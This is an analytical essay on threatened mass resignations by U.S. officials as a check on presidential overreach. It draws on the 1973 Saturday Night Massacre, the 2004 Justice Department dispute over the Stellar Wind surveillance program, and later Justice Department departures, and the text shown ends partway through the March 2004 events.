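# Threatened mass resignations by officials as a check on executive overreach

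## How a threat to resign is supposed to restrain a president

Senior U.S. officials have occasionally tried to stop a president from doing something by threatening to resign together if he did it. The best-known episodes come from the Justice Department. In 2004 its leaders threatened to resign if George W. Bush renewed a surveillance program they thought illegal, and in January 2021 its leaders threatened to resign if Donald Trump replaced the acting attorney general. Both presidents gave way, at least in part. In 1973 Richard Nixon's attorney general resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal, but Nixon still got the dismissal that evening.

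It is not obvious why a threat to resign would ever restrain a president. Most of the people who have made one are political appointees, whom the president chooses and can usually dismiss at will. In *President Trump and the Shallow State*, Pfiffner counts about 4,000 posts that the president can fill. An appointee who objects to an order is already a nuisance to the president who gave it. If he resigns, the president is rid of a critic without having to fire him, and can look for a successor willing to carry out the order.

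Whether it is more than that depends on what the president loses along with the official, and so on who holds which post.

### Posts and stand-ins at the Justice Department

The attorney general heads the Justice Department, and the deputy attorney general runs it day to day. The solicitor general represents the government before the Supreme Court. Assistant attorneys general lead the main divisions, and one of them leads the Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions guide the whole executive branch. The president appoints these officials with the Senate's consent. Thousands of career officials work under them, including most federal prosecutors, whom the government hires on merit and who normally stay on when presidents change.

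Career staff, as Pfiffner describes their code, stay neutral between the parties and carry out lawful and ethical instructions whatever their private views. Appointees are partisans whose job is to advance the president's agenda. A president can therefore attribute a career lawyer's objection to politics more easily than an objection from one of his own appointees.

A vacancy in a top post seldom stops a department's work. If the attorney general's post is vacant, the deputy takes over. For most other senior posts, the Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 lets the chief assistant step in or the president pick another Senate-confirmed official or a senior employee of the same department, usually for up to 210 days. Trump fired Attorney General Pam Bondi in April 2026, and Todd Blanche was still leading the department as acting attorney general two months later (Rowe, 2026, *Trump expected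 to nominate Todd Blanche as attorney general*).

Three more senior officials left within days of the midterm elections that November, Deese (2026) reported in *DOJ departures mount after Trump's midterm losses*. The head of the Civil Division then submitted his resignation, according to ABC News' *DOJ leadership shakeup continues as Civil Division chief steps down* (2026). If every announced departure goes ahead and no replacements arrive, only three of the eleven assistant attorney general posts will have Senate-confirmed holders, according to Politico figures cited in Political Wire's *Trump's Department of Justice Is Running Short of Leaders* (2026). A department can evidently run on stand-ins, but each departure leaves fewer people with the experience and legal standing to fill in, so the next one should be harder to absorb.

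Officials threaten to resign as a group mainly because an official who leaves alone hands his powers to the next in line. If the next few officials in line would resign too, the president has to look far down the department, or outside it, for someone willing to do what he wants, and other people will notice.

### Four ways to object

An official who will not carry out an order can resign quietly, citing health or family reasons. The president then has to fill the post, but nobody outside the administration learns of the dispute.

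An official can resign in protest, which means leaving over a disagreement with an order or policy and saying so. Four young American diplomats did this one after another in the early 1990s over policy in Bosnia. The Intercept's *Should Officials Resign When the Government Goes Crazy* (2017) describes how the first resignation shocked Washington.

An official can also stay, refuse the order, and make the president dismiss him. Sally Yates, the acting attorney general in January 2017, told Justice Department lawyers not to defend Trump's travel ban and was fired the same day. Davis, in *Muslim Ban or Otherwise*, points out that she wrote her memo while in office, unlike any statement an official makes after resigning. Waiting to be dismissed may also complicate the succession, because the Vacancies Act applies when an officer dies, resigns or cannot do the job, and lawyers disagree about whether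 a firing counts. Outsiders can find it hard to tell a firing from a resignation. According to Kuo (2026), in *Three Top DOJ Officials Are Out*, a commentary hostile to the administration, Blanche thanked and praised the department's national security chief when announcing his exit in November 2026, but Bloomberg Law reported that Blanche had ordered him to resign.

A group threat to resign differs from all of these in its timing. Several officials tell their superior, before he acts, that they will all leave if he takes a specific step. Once officials have resigned, the damage to the president is done, and he has little reason to retreat unless he fears that more will follow. If they have only threatened to resign, he can avoid the damage by backing down. To restrain him, the threat must be credible, meaning that he believes the officials will carry it out.

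A single official can occasionally restrain a president by threatening to resign. When the Reagan administration planned lie detector tests for officials with access to highly classified information, Secretary of State George Shultz told reporters that he would leave the day the government told him it did not trust him. The White House quickly backed down. Few appointees would be as awkward to lose as Shultz was, so the rest need to make the threat as a group.

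In *Should We Stay or Should We Go*, the law professor Kathleen Clark (2021) sorts resignations and threats to resign by what they can achieve. An individual resignation lets one person escape an objectionable situation. A group resignation sends a public message of disapproval, as when business leaders left Trump's advisory councils in August 2017. A group threat can give officials leverage to press for a change, because it may create room to resist that they did not have before, but Clark adds that it must come from a large number of high-profile officials. Her two examples, the confrontations of 2004 and 2021, show that a threat can work, but they are little evidence of how often, since both were successes and both came from the same department.

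### What a president stands to lose

Some orders need a particular official's signature. The attorney general had certified by signature that the president's authorization of the 2004 surveillance program was lawful in form and substance. More often, a replacement can sign. The senior American diplomat in Beijing resigned in June 2017, as Clark recounts, because his post required him to deliver formal notice that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement. Any other diplomat could deliver the notice, and the country left the agreement anyway. Skill is harder to replace quickly than a signature, since a new prosecutor who takes over a complicated case has to learn it first.

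The president may also lose legal cover. An opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel reassures officials who worry that carrying out an order could land them in court. If the office's lawyers leave, saying that the order is unlawful, those officials have reason to hesitate. Erica Newland, a junior lawyer in that office under Trump, was responsible for tailoring his executive actions to make them lawful. At first she thought that narrowing them limited the damage. According to Clark, she came to believe that it had made the travel bans easier for courts to accept, and that she and her colleagues should have withheld their services entirely. Her account is consistent with the court rulings, since lower courts blocked the early versions and the Supreme Court upheld the third, but no one can say how the courts would have treated a third version written without the lawyers' help.

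The threat also works through how people outside the executive branch would react to a resignation. Congress, judges and voters see little of what happens inside the branch, and they can learn something from a resignation because the official has given up a good job to send the message. A president who lets his own lawyers resign can expect hearings and hostile questions. The departures of 1973 did not save the prosecutor, but Shapiro (1976), in *Book Review*, credits them with giving the House impeachment inquiry its initial push.

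Departures can also spread. Robert Bork, the solicitor general who carried out Nixon's order, told a House subcommittee that if he too had refused and resigned, he doubted that any of the department's presidential appointees or senior officers would have stayed. The testimony, which Shapiro quotes, is good evidence that people at the top took the danger of a mass exit seriously. But Bork gave that danger as his reason for obeying, so the prospect of an empty department can frighten the next official in line into complying as easily as it can frighten a president into backing down.

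Finally, resignations can delay the president. Finding and installing a willing successor takes days at least, and if the order is tied to a date, as Trump's plans were in January 2021, that delay may be enough to stop it. But officials can also cause delay without threatening to resign. Pfiffner describes how Gary Cohn, Trump's chief economic adviser, removed a letter ending the trade agreement with South Korea from the president's desk because he expected Trump to sign it if he saw it. The agreement survived. A colleague did the same with a draft announcement on the Paris agreement, but Trump later withdrew anyway. Appointees who want to keep their jobs have reason to prefer this kind of quiet obstruction to a threat to resign.

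### Exit, voice and the American habit of leaving quietly

Most later writers describe these choices in terms taken from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with a firm, an organization or a country can leave, which he called exit, or speak up and try to put things right, which he called voice. Loyalty inclines them to stay and fight. A threat to resign is voice backed by the prospect of exit, which makes superiors listen. But if officials carry out the threat, the department loses its objectors and will resist the president's next order less. Hirschman warned that voice weakens, sometimes fatally, when an organization's most valuable members leave.

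He also noted the "extreme reluctance of Americans in public office to resign" over policies they oppose, which he found odd in a country that emigrants founded and whose citizens have admired exit ever since.

Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck measured that reluctance in *Resignation in Protest* (1975). They studied 389 people who had held the rank of assistant secretary or higher, or a senior White House post, and who resigned between 1900 and 1970, excluding those who had presumably left because of age or ill health. They counted a resignation as a protest if the person criticized the government in terms "reasonably loud, clear, and, above all, attributable" at any point from six months before leaving to two years after. Only 34 people, or 8.7 percent, did so. Weisband and Franck then followed the later careers of both the protesters and the others, as well as those of 78 people who had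 resigned from office in Britain. Martin Herz set out the results in a review for the Foreign Service Journal (1975).

| | Resigned quietly | Of these, later regained an equal or higher post | Resigned in protest | Of these, later regained an equal or higher post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 355 | 73 (20.6%) | 34 | 1 (3%) |
| Britain | 36 | 15 (41.7%) | 42 | 19 (45.2%) |

If the American protesters had returned at the same rate as their quiet colleagues, about seven of them would have regained such a post. A gap that wide would rarely arise by chance. Weisband and Franck interpreted it as a penalty, arguing that American politics rewards team players and shuts out people who break ranks. A British minister who resigns, by contrast, keeps his seat in Parliament, and with it a platform and a career. Weisband and Franck proposed a constitutional amendment that would require presidents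 to choose their cabinets from members of Congress.

Shapiro did not accept that the figures show a penalty, since a protester may have stayed out of office because the other party took power or because he was sick of government. The count also misses people who fought by other means. It would class Thomas Jefferson as a quiet resigner because he left George Washington's cabinet in 1793 without attacking him, even though he then built the first opposition party. These are fair objections to the explanation, but they do not undermine the finding that very few senior Americans resigned in public protest. An official weighing a protest in 1970 could still see that hardly any earlier protesters had come back.

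The two sides also disagreed about how useful a public resignation is. Weisband and Franck thought that it gives the public inside information and gives opponents of a policy a respectable leader. Herz, in the Foreign Service Journal review, replied that opponents of the Vietnam War had never lacked information, and that even the Pentagon Papers, the leaked secret history of the war, changed few minds. Shapiro added that a man who has just resigned wants vindication and may slant his account. He was less dismissive of threats to resign. He feared that cabinet members with their own political base, as under the proposed amendment, could force a president to abandon options merely by threatening to leave.

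A heavy career penalty for resigning would give the president more reason to suspect that officials are bluffing when they threaten to resign. But if they did resign, it would also give outsiders more reason to believe that something is badly wrong. The study cannot show which effect is larger, because it counted resignations but not threats that succeeded without them.

### Five questions to put to each case

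Any study of resignation threats is likely to miss some that worked, because a successful threat leaves all the officials in their posts and may stay secret for years, whereas a failed one makes headlines. Asking the same five questions about each case helps keep the cases comparable.

1. Did officials make a threat? The president must have learned, before he acted, that they would leave. White House counsel Donald McGahn refused to have the special counsel Robert Mueller removed and, as Pfiffner notes, prepared to resign. Preparing to resign puts no pressure on a president who does not know about it.
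2. Did the president believe it? Most of the evidence comes from the people who made the threat, and they have an interest in thinking that it counted.
3. Did the order change? A president can cancel an order, narrow it, or keep the substance and find another legal basis.
4. Did the change last? Trump's staff and his defense secretary held up his tariffs on steel in 2017, and he imposed them later.
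5. Would it have happened anyway? A president may already be wavering, or a colleague may simply persuade him. Jim Mattis, the defense secretary, eventually talked Trump out of abandoning the South Korean trade agreement, and Pfiffner mentions no threat to resign. With so few cases, the best available test is to compare what the president intended before he heard the threat with what he did afterwards, and to find out what else he heard in between.

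## The record of 1973: resignations that did not stop the order

On October 20, 1973, President Nixon ordered Attorney General Elliot Richardson to fire Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. Richardson resigned rather than comply, and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused. Solicitor General Robert Bork then fired Cox. The episode soon became known as the Saturday Night Massacre.

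Cox lost his job, but within three days Nixon agreed to hand over the White House tapes Cox had demanded, and within two weeks he accepted a new prosecutor who was harder to remove. It is hard to say how much credit Richardson and Ruckelshaus deserve for that, because the public learned of their departures and Cox's dismissal at the same time.

### What Richardson had promised

The scandal began with a break-in at the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building in June 1972. By the following spring, the evidence pointed toward the White House, and the attorney general had resigned. Some senators said publicly that they would confirm Richardson as his replacement only if he appointed a special prosecutor.

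They then spent two weeks bargaining over the terms. According to the 1975 report of the Watergate Special Prosecution Force, the office Cox went on to lead, senators wanted the prosecutor to have "final" authority. Richardson offered "full" authority, because the law made the attorney general answerable for the whole department. One candidate turned the job down before the terms were settled, and another withdrew because he thought he would have too little independence. Richardson eventually agreed not to interfere with the prosecutor's decisions, and not to remove him except for "extraordinary improprieties." Cox accepted on that basis. He told the senators that Richardson had kept only the power to give him hell if he did not do the job, The Harvard Crimson reported that May.

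Richardson promised the Senate that he would follow these terms. He also issued them as a Justice Department regulation, which applied to anyone who ran the department, not only to the people who had made the promise.

Richardson did not always side with Cox. Over the summer he passed on White House complaints that Cox was straying beyond his charter. In August he proposed rewriting the charter more narrowly and suggested that Cox take on a national security consultant to deal with the intelligence agencies. Cox resisted both ideas, and Richardson dropped them. When the prosecutors' report made these exchanges public, Richardson replied that he and Cox had settled their differences without confrontation, according to Time's *WATERGATE*. His refusal in October is more telling because he had been willing to press Cox on almost everything short of Cox's independence.

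### The tapes and the Stennis proposal

In July 1973 a former White House aide told a Senate committee that Nixon had been secretly recording his own conversations. Cox asked for the tapes of nine of them. When Nixon refused, Cox obtained a subpoena on behalf of the grand jury. Nixon's lawyers argued that a president's conversations were confidential, and that Cox, who worked for the executive branch, could not demand papers its head had decided to withhold. Judge John Sirica rejected these arguments in August, and the federal appeals court in Washington largely upheld him on October 12. The ruling required Nixon to give the tapes to Sirica, who would pass the relevant parts to the grand jury. Nixon had until Friday, October 19, to appeal to the Supreme Court.

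The White House instead tried to make a deal through Richardson. On Monday, Richardson warned Cox of "serious consequences" if they did not agree by Friday. The written proposal followed on Wednesday. White House staff would prepare transcripts of the parts about Watergate, and one person chosen by the president would check them against the tapes. The reviewer could paraphrase language that might embarrass Nixon. Nixon chose Senator John Stennis of Mississippi, who was reportedly hard of hearing.

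Cox was willing to let an outsider verify the transcripts, but he objected to giving the job to one man working in secret with the White House. He also wanted a guarantee that he would get the actual tapes if a trial court required them. The larger difficulty was that, as Cox understood the terms, he could not subpoena any other White House tapes or papers. Charles Alan Wright, the president's lawyer, replied that the ban covered only Nixon's private papers and meetings, but those were the records that mattered most.

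On Friday night Nixon announced he would not appeal and would go ahead with the Stennis plan. He also sent Richardson a letter directing him to order Cox to stop seeking presidential tapes through the courts. Richardson told Cox about the letter but made clear he was not passing on its instruction. So Richardson had declined one order from the president before he received the order to dismiss Cox.

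### Saturday, October 20

Cox held a televised press conference at noon. *Archibald Cox, Watergate and the Saturday Night Massacre* (Wilson, 2025) reprints the opening, in which he said that he was "certainly not out to get the President of the United States." He said that the White House had told him it would not obey the court order, and that he thought it his duty to bring that to the court's attention. He added that edited summaries would probably not be admissible at a trial.

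Richardson called Ruckelshaus and Bork into his office that afternoon. The most detailed account of what followed is a chronology the Justice Department drew up in 1987, after Ronald Reagan nominated Bork to the Supreme Court. Keisler circulated it among White House lawyers in *The Firing of Archibald Cox* (1987). It was meant to help Bork, but the internal version also notes where witnesses disagree. It relies mainly on Bork's own statements and on an account by James Doyle, Cox's former press officer.

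Richardson said that his commitment to the Senate prevented him from dismissing Cox. He asked Ruckelshaus whether he could do it, and Ruckelshaus thought for a minute and said no. Then he asked Bork, who paced around the office before answering that he could, but that he ought to resign afterwards.

Richardson went to the White House, where Alexander Haig, the chief of staff, asked him to dismiss Cox. He refused and then met with Nixon. War had broken out in the Middle East two weeks earlier, and Nixon argued that the Soviet Union would take advantage of a president who looked weak. He suggested that Richardson dismiss Cox now and resign in a week, when the crisis had cooled. Richardson resigned immediately. Haig then telephoned Ruckelshaus with the same order and the same suggestion, and Ruckelshaus also refused. The White House announced that it had fired Ruckelshaus, although Nixon wrote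 in his letter to Bork that evening that Ruckelshaus had resigned.

Bork came to the phone at the end of that call, and Haig asked him to come to the White House. There Bork signed a letter that Nixon's lawyers had drafted. In it, he told Cox that he had taken over as acting attorney general and was discharging him "as instructed by the President," and gave no other reason.

At 9:05 p.m. FBI agents occupied the prosecutors' offices on Haig's instructions, to stop anyone from removing documents. Other agents went to Richardson's and Ruckelshaus's offices. The prosecutors had expected trouble, so earlier that week they had copied their most sensitive papers and put some of the copies in bank safe-deposit boxes. They gathered at the office that night, agreed not to act hastily, and went home around midnight.

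### Why Bork signed, and why he stayed

Bork gave several reasons for dismissing Cox. He believed the president had the legal power to do so. Unlike Richardson and Ruckelshaus, he had made no commitment to the Senate. He was also the last official in the department's line of succession, and Richardson had told him that Nixon would get rid of Cox one way or another. He thought a third refusal would only bring on the mass exit he later described to Congress.

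By his own account, Bork wanted to resign after signing the letter that fired Cox, so that nobody would think he was an "apparatchik" who had obeyed to save himself. Richardson told him to stay because the department needed continuity. Ruckelshaus agreed, and promised that he and Richardson would say publicly that they had urged Bork to stay. According to The Daily Beast's *Bork and Watergate*, Richardson feared that the White House would otherwise install one of its own lawyers to head the department.

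The accounts agree that they urged Bork to keep the department running, but it is less certain whether they also urged him to dismiss Cox. Bork testified in 1973 that they had neither encouraged nor discouraged him. In a 1984 interview he recalled Richardson saying, "You've got to do it," and in Doyle's account Richardson added that Bork had "the nerve and the brains." Bork gave the milder version within weeks of the event, so it probably deserves more weight.

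ABA Journal's *Bork's posthumous book tells of Nixon's promise after Saturday Night Massacre* describes a passage in Bork's memoir in which Nixon promises him the next Supreme Court vacancy. Bork had testified in 1973 that Haig did not mention the Court to him that evening. Both statements can be true, since the memoir places Nixon's promise after Bork had complied. The promise shows that Nixon wanted to reward Bork, but it is weak evidence that Bork signed to get a reward.

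Bork's later conduct is better evidence for his stated motive. He and Henry Petersen, the head of the Criminal Division, told Cox's staff that their work would continue without White House interference. The prosecutors' own report confirms that the two men gave these assurances and that Petersen renewed the prosecutors' outstanding requests for White House documents. According to the chronology that Keisler circulated, Bork also refused an order from Haig to dismiss three more of the senior prosecutors. That claim needs some caution because it favors Bork and the chronology's source for it is a magazine item.

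Cox's staff faced a similar choice. They were furious, and some doubted the office would survive, but they decided to keep working for the time being. They were back before the grand jury on Tuesday, as scheduled. If they had walked out in protest, Nixon would have been rid of his most dangerous investigators without dismissing them.

### The weekend's reaction

Messages supporting Cox began to arrive after his press conference, and the volume rose sharply when the White House announced the departures. According to figures collected by the Watergate Special Prosecution Force, Western Union had received more than 160,000 telegrams by October 23 and had brought in extra teleprinters to handle the backlog. By October 29 the total sent to Washington had passed 350,000.

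On October 22, NBC News published a poll begun on the night of the dismissal. It found that 75 percent of Americans opposed the dismissal and 48 percent favored Nixon's resignation. They were almost evenly split on impeachment, with 44 percent for and 43 percent against. The Associated Press questioned 75 of the 435 members of the House of Representatives and found 44 for impeachment and 17 undecided. Because the survey was small and conducted over a holiday weekend, it is weak evidence of how the House would have voted.

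The actions of Republican leaders were more important. On the morning of October 23, the party's House leaders told a presidential adviser that they would not try to block impeachment proceedings unless Nixon gave the tapes to the court. They also asked for a new special prosecutor. By the time the House convened at noon, its Judiciary Committee had seven impeachment resolutions. At two o'clock, Wright told Judge Sirica that the president would comply fully with the court order.

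Haig explained the reversal to reporters that afternoon. He cited several reasons, including the threat of impeachment while the country had no vice president. Spiro Agnew had resigned on October 10.

### A new prosecutor and a court ruling

Bork had formally abolished the special prosecutor's office on October 23, but members of both parties wanted an independent prosecutor. Senate Republican leaders warned that if Nixon would not name a new one, they would support, or at least not oppose, a bill to let a court do it. On October 26, Nixon announced that Bork would appoint one.

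Haig approached Leon Jaworski, a former president of the American Bar Association, who would take the job only if he could sue the president for evidence. Haig left the room and returned to say that Nixon agreed. The Justice Department's 1987 public summary described Jaworski as Bork's choice and credited Bork with persuading Nixon to accept him. The internal chronology includes Doyle's less flattering version, in which Haig proposed the candidates and Jaworski thought Haig was in charge.

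Jaworski received Cox's powers, and Nixon also promised not to dismiss him without first consulting eight congressional leaders from both parties and finding that their consensus supported the dismissal. Bork wrote this promise into the new regulation, and on November 19 he extended it to any attempt to narrow Jaworski's jurisdiction. Congress considered bills that went further, but none became law.

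Meanwhile, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and three members of Congress had sued Bork. On November 14, Gesell (1973) ruled in *Nader v. Bork* that the dismissal was illegal. The judge reasoned that the attorney general could normally have dismissed Cox at will, but had issued a regulation that allowed dismissal only for extraordinary impropriety, and a regulation binds the department that makes it. Nobody claimed that Cox had committed such an impropriety. Bork's later abolition of the office did not make the dismissal legal, because he re-established the office in almost identical form within three weeks. The judge called this reversal "a ruse" to get rid of Cox.

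Bork had thought himself free to act because, unlike his superiors, he had made no promise to the Senate. Gesell held that those promises had no legal effect and that the regulation bound whoever was running the department, which by that Saturday evening was Bork. In fairness to Bork, he had to decide in an afternoon, and Richardson does not seem to have told him that the dismissal would be unlawful. Cox had not joined the lawsuit or asked for his job back, and Gesell refused to reinstate him or interrupt Jaworski's work.

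### What the resignations changed

The first of the five questions set out earlier is whether officials made a threat, and in 1973 they did so only partly. Richardson told Nixon in person that he would resign rather than dismiss Cox, and Ruckelshaus had decided earlier that week to do the same. But they never jointly warned Nixon that he would lose them both, and they did not ask Bork to join them. They helped persuade Bork to stay, which made it easier for Nixon to find someone who would take the vacant post and carry out the order.

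Nixon evidently believed Richardson would resign, because he tried to negotiate the date, but he thought he could withstand the loss. The order did not change, and Cox never returned. Nixon did change his position on the tapes and on having an independent prosecutor, and the change on the prosecutor lasted. In May 1974, Nixon's lawyers again argued that a special prosecutor could not take the president to court. Jaworski immediately reported this to both Judiciary Committees. The Senate committee backed him the next day, and he stayed in office.

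If Richardson had signed the dismissal letter himself, there would still have been an outcry, because much of the anger was about the loss of Cox, who had just explained himself on national television. The Los Angeles Times' *Watergate's Saturday Night Massacre gets more interesting with age* (2013) describes the move against him as most Americans' first close look at the scandal. An earlier Los Angeles Times opinion piece, *Take the Watergate Label Off Bork*, says that Bork set off what Haig called a "firestorm" by dismissing Cox.

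The courts would have put pressure on Nixon in any case. The appeals court had ruled, the time for an appeal had run out, and Sirica had called a hearing for that Tuesday afternoon, so Nixon had to comply or openly defy a judge. The Republican ultimatum came only hours before the hearing, so the timing does not show which of the two made him comply. The Watergate Special Prosecution Force concluded that public reaction played a substantial part, which seems right. But it did not separate the reaction to the resignations from the reaction to the dismissal.

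The resignations explain even less of Nixon's fall in August 1974. In July, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a subpoena for recordings of 64 conversations. Transcripts that Nixon released on August 5 showed him, six days after the break-in, ordering steps to hide his aides' involvement from the FBI. He resigned on August 9. The tapes would have been just as damaging if Richardson had stayed. The resignations mattered earlier, because they helped ensure that a prosecutor with the power to demand the tapes was still in office.

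Richardson was harder for Nixon's defenders to dismiss as partisan than Cox was. Cox had served in a Democratic administration, and Haig was telling reporters that people in the White House worried about the politics of Cox's staff. Richardson was a Republican whom Nixon had chosen to run first the Defense Department and then the Justice Department. At a televised press conference on October 23, he declined to accuse the president of obstructing the investigation but said that in Cox's place he would have acted as Cox did. He also called for a new special prosecutor, as Republican leaders in Congress were doing. The resignations probably made the outcry larger and harder for Nixon's party to ignore, but they were unlikely to have been its main cause.

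A joint refusal that included Bork might have done more, if only by delaying the dismissal. Nixon gave way on the tapes within three days, and if the White House had still been looking for someone to sign the letter on Tuesday, Cox might have kept his job. But much of the pressure on Nixon came from the dismissal itself, so it might have built up more slowly if nobody had fired Cox.

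## The record of 2004: the surveillance program and the hospital visit

On March 11, 2004, President George W. Bush renewed a secret surveillance program, although the Justice Department's leaders had refused to certify that it was legal. By the next morning, several of them had drafted resignation letters, and Bush learned that the director of the FBI was about to resign over the program too. On March 17 he agreed to change the parts they objected to, and nobody resigned over it that month.

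Most of the evidence comes from inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies. The *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) is a short joint account by the inspectors general of the Justice Department, the Defense Department, the CIA, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The Justice Department inspector general's *Review of the Department of Justice's Involvement with the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) is far longer, and the government later released it with many passages blacked out. The investigators had notes that some participants made at the time, but several of the main figures at the White House would not talk to them, so the record is much fuller on the Justice Department's side.

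### What Stellar Wind collected

Three weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Bush authorized the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to conduct surveillance inside the United States without a court order. The program's code name was Stellar Wind. Patrick Philbin, a Justice Department lawyer who later reviewed it, sorted the collection into three "baskets": the content of telephone calls and emails, telephone metadata (records of which number called which), and similar records for email. The NSA gathered metadata in bulk so that analysts could start from a suspect's phone number or email address and trace his contacts, and then their contacts.

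The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) normally required an order from a special court for this kind of surveillance. Bush instead authorized it himself in writing, for about 45 days at a time, on a finding that an extraordinary emergency continued. Before each renewal, intelligence analysts assessed the terrorist threat in what some of them came to call the "scary memos." The Office of Legal Counsel checked that the threat justified continuing the program, and Attorney General John Ashcroft certified the authorization "as to form and legality."

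The Inspectors General reported that no law required Ashcroft's signature. Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel, told them that the signature reassured the NSA and the private companies that cooperated, and that it would help politically if Congress looked into the program. Without the signature, a president would therefore lose legal cover but could still issue the order.

### Why Goldsmith and Philbin objected

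John Yoo, a lawyer in the Office of Legal Counsel, did all of the Justice Department's legal analysis of the program until May 2003. The White House controlled who could know about the program and did not tell Yoo's supervisor. When the NSA's general counsel asked to see Yoo's opinion, David Addington, Vice President Dick Cheney's counsel, refused.

Yoo had argued that FISA could not restrict the president's power to conduct national security surveillance. Philbin, who took over from him, noticed that Yoo had left out a provision of FISA that lets the president wiretap without a warrant for 15 days after Congress declares war. This suggests that Congress meant the law to apply in wartime. Yoo had also ignored the Supreme Court's leading case on how the president and Congress share power, and had described some of the NSA's activities inaccurately. Jack Goldsmith, who became head of the office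 in October 2003, came to share Philbin's concerns.

The two men tried to find a stronger legal basis for the program. They now argued that when Congress authorized force against those behind the September 11 attacks, it also authorized surveillance of the same enemy. James Comey, the new deputy attorney general, told investigators that because the program was already running, they looked for reasonable arguments rather than the best reading of the law. Even under that lenient test, they could not find support for some of the collection. The government blacked out the details in the released report, but a draft NSA review that leaked in 2013 indicates that the main problem was the bulk collection of internet metadata. The officials who nearly resigned in March 2004 thus accepted much of Stellar Wind, including warrantless interception of al-Qaeda's calls.

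Goldsmith and Philbin took their doubts to Gonzales and Addington in December 2003. According to Goldsmith's notes, Gonzales and Addington said they would "pull the plug" if the problems were serious enough, but they bristled when Goldsmith asked to bring in Comey. Comey learned of the program only on February 17, 2004, about three weeks before the next renewal was due.

### From Ashcroft's illness to the hospital visit

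On March 4 Comey explained the problem to Ashcroft over lunch, using salt and pepper shakers and a knife to stand for the three baskets. Ashcroft, who had certified the program about 20 times, told him to "just fix it." A few hours later Ashcroft went into the hospital with severe pancreatitis, and Comey took over his powers.

The next day Gonzales asked Goldsmith for a letter confirming that Yoo's opinions "covered the program." In response, Goldsmith and Philbin reread the opinions and concluded that the opinions did not cover the program, because Yoo had not described what the NSA was actually doing. Over the weekend they told Gonzales and Addington that some activities had to stop, but both men disagreed.

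On Tuesday, March 9, Gonzales asked for a 30-day extension, to last until Ashcroft was well enough to sign, and Goldsmith refused. At noon Cheney suggested to a group that did not include Comey that Bush might have to renew the program without the department's approval. Robert Mueller, the FBI director, replied, "I could have a problem with that," and added that the FBI would have to review whether it could legally keep taking part. That afternoon Cheney warned Comey that refusing to certify the program would risk thousands of lives. Comey was willing to concede that the program was valuable but would not certify the disputed activities unless they changed.

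The department had reversed its advice after two and a half years, while the attorney general was in intensive care. Goldsmith told the investigators that this must have looked to the White House like a "palace coup," and that he could understand why.

On March 10 Cheney and others briefed eight congressional leaders without inviting anyone from the Justice Department. Gonzales later testified that the leaders had agreed the program should continue, but three Democrats who attended denied it. Bush then sent Gonzales and Andrew Card, his chief of staff, to see Ashcroft, who had undergone surgery the day before and whose wife was refusing all calls.

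Comey was being driven home when he heard about the visit. He had his driver turn on the emergency lights, then ran up the hospital stairs. He testified in 2007 that he feared the visitors would ask Ashcroft to overrule him (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Preserving Prosecutorial Independence*, 2007). Goldsmith and Philbin joined him. Mueller, by phone, told the FBI agents on guard not to let anyone remove Comey from the room.

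Gonzales and Card came in at 7:35 p.m. with the new authorization in an envelope. Ashcroft, who was on morphine, lifted his head from the pillow and spent about two minutes explaining what was wrong with the program. He then said that his view did not matter, because Comey was the attorney general now. The visitors left after five minutes.

Gonzales said he would not have gone to the hospital if he had thought Ashcroft lacked the authority to sign, and that Ashcroft deserved to know what the congressional leaders thought. The next day a White House lawyer complained that nobody had told his office that Comey was in charge. A Justice Department official looked for proof that it had been told and found the fax confirmation in a wastebasket. The Office of the Inspector General concluded that the White House had known Comey was in charge, and that its conduct looked like an attempt to get around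 him.

Card demanded that Comey come to the White House that night. Comey refused to meet him without a witness and brought Theodore Olson, the solicitor general. By Comey's account, Card was worried because he had heard that many people at the department were about to resign. So Bush's closest aide knew of possible resignations before Bush signed the renewal the next morning, though it is unclear whether he told the president.

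### The renewal and the resignation letters

On March 11 Bush renewed the program until May 6, and Gonzales certified it in the attorney general's place. The new authorization asserted that the president's powers as commander in chief overrode any law to the contrary, including FISA. It also stated that the attorney general had approved the same activities before. Ashcroft complained that this statement was inappropriate, and the White House dropped it from later authorizations.

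Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, consulted his senior staff and decided to continue the program without Comey's signature. He told the investigators that congressional leaders supported the program, that the Justice Department had approved it for years, and that his own lawyers considered it legal. The officials who objected now had little leverage left except the threat to resign.

Comey drafted a resignation letter soon after the hospital visit, and Goldsmith drafted one at about the same time. Goldsmith also listed his grievances, among them the "shameful" hospital visit and what he called lies about shutting the program down. Daniel Levin, Ashcroft's counselor, gave Comey a signed letter to use however he thought best. Levin was not sure he shared Goldsmith's legal view, but he thought the White House's conduct at the hospital had been outrageous, and he hoped the letter might help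 change its mind.

Comey testified that Ashcroft's chief of staff, David Ayres, asked him not to resign until Ashcroft was well enough to resign with him (KPBS, 2007). Ayres asked the same of Goldsmith. The delay may have helped them, because Bush would have had less to gain by giving way if they had left on March 11.

James Baker, the career official who handled the department's applications to the surveillance court, considered resigning but decided to stay. He wanted to protect his staff and the department's relationship with the court. He also feared what it would mean for the rule of law if the White House accepted mass resignations rather than change the program.

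At about 1:30 a.m. on March 12, Mueller wrote a letter by hand. In it, he stated that he would withdraw the FBI from the program unless the attorney general clarified that it was legal, and that he would resign if Bush ordered the FBI to continue without that advice. He planned to have the letter typed and hand it in.

### What Bush heard on March 12

Comey and Mueller went to the White House that morning for the daily briefing on terrorist threats, and afterwards Bush took Comey into his private study, where they talked for about 15 minutes. Bush complained that he was hearing about the legal problems at the last minute. Comey answered that the president's staff had known for weeks and was serving him badly. Bush asked for time until May 6 and promised to shut the program down then if Congress had not changed the law. Comey still refused to certify the program. He said he felt as if he were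 standing on railroad tracks with a train about to run over his career. The Office of the Inspector General does not record him telling Bush outright that he would resign, but as he was leaving, he told Bush that Mueller would resign that morning.

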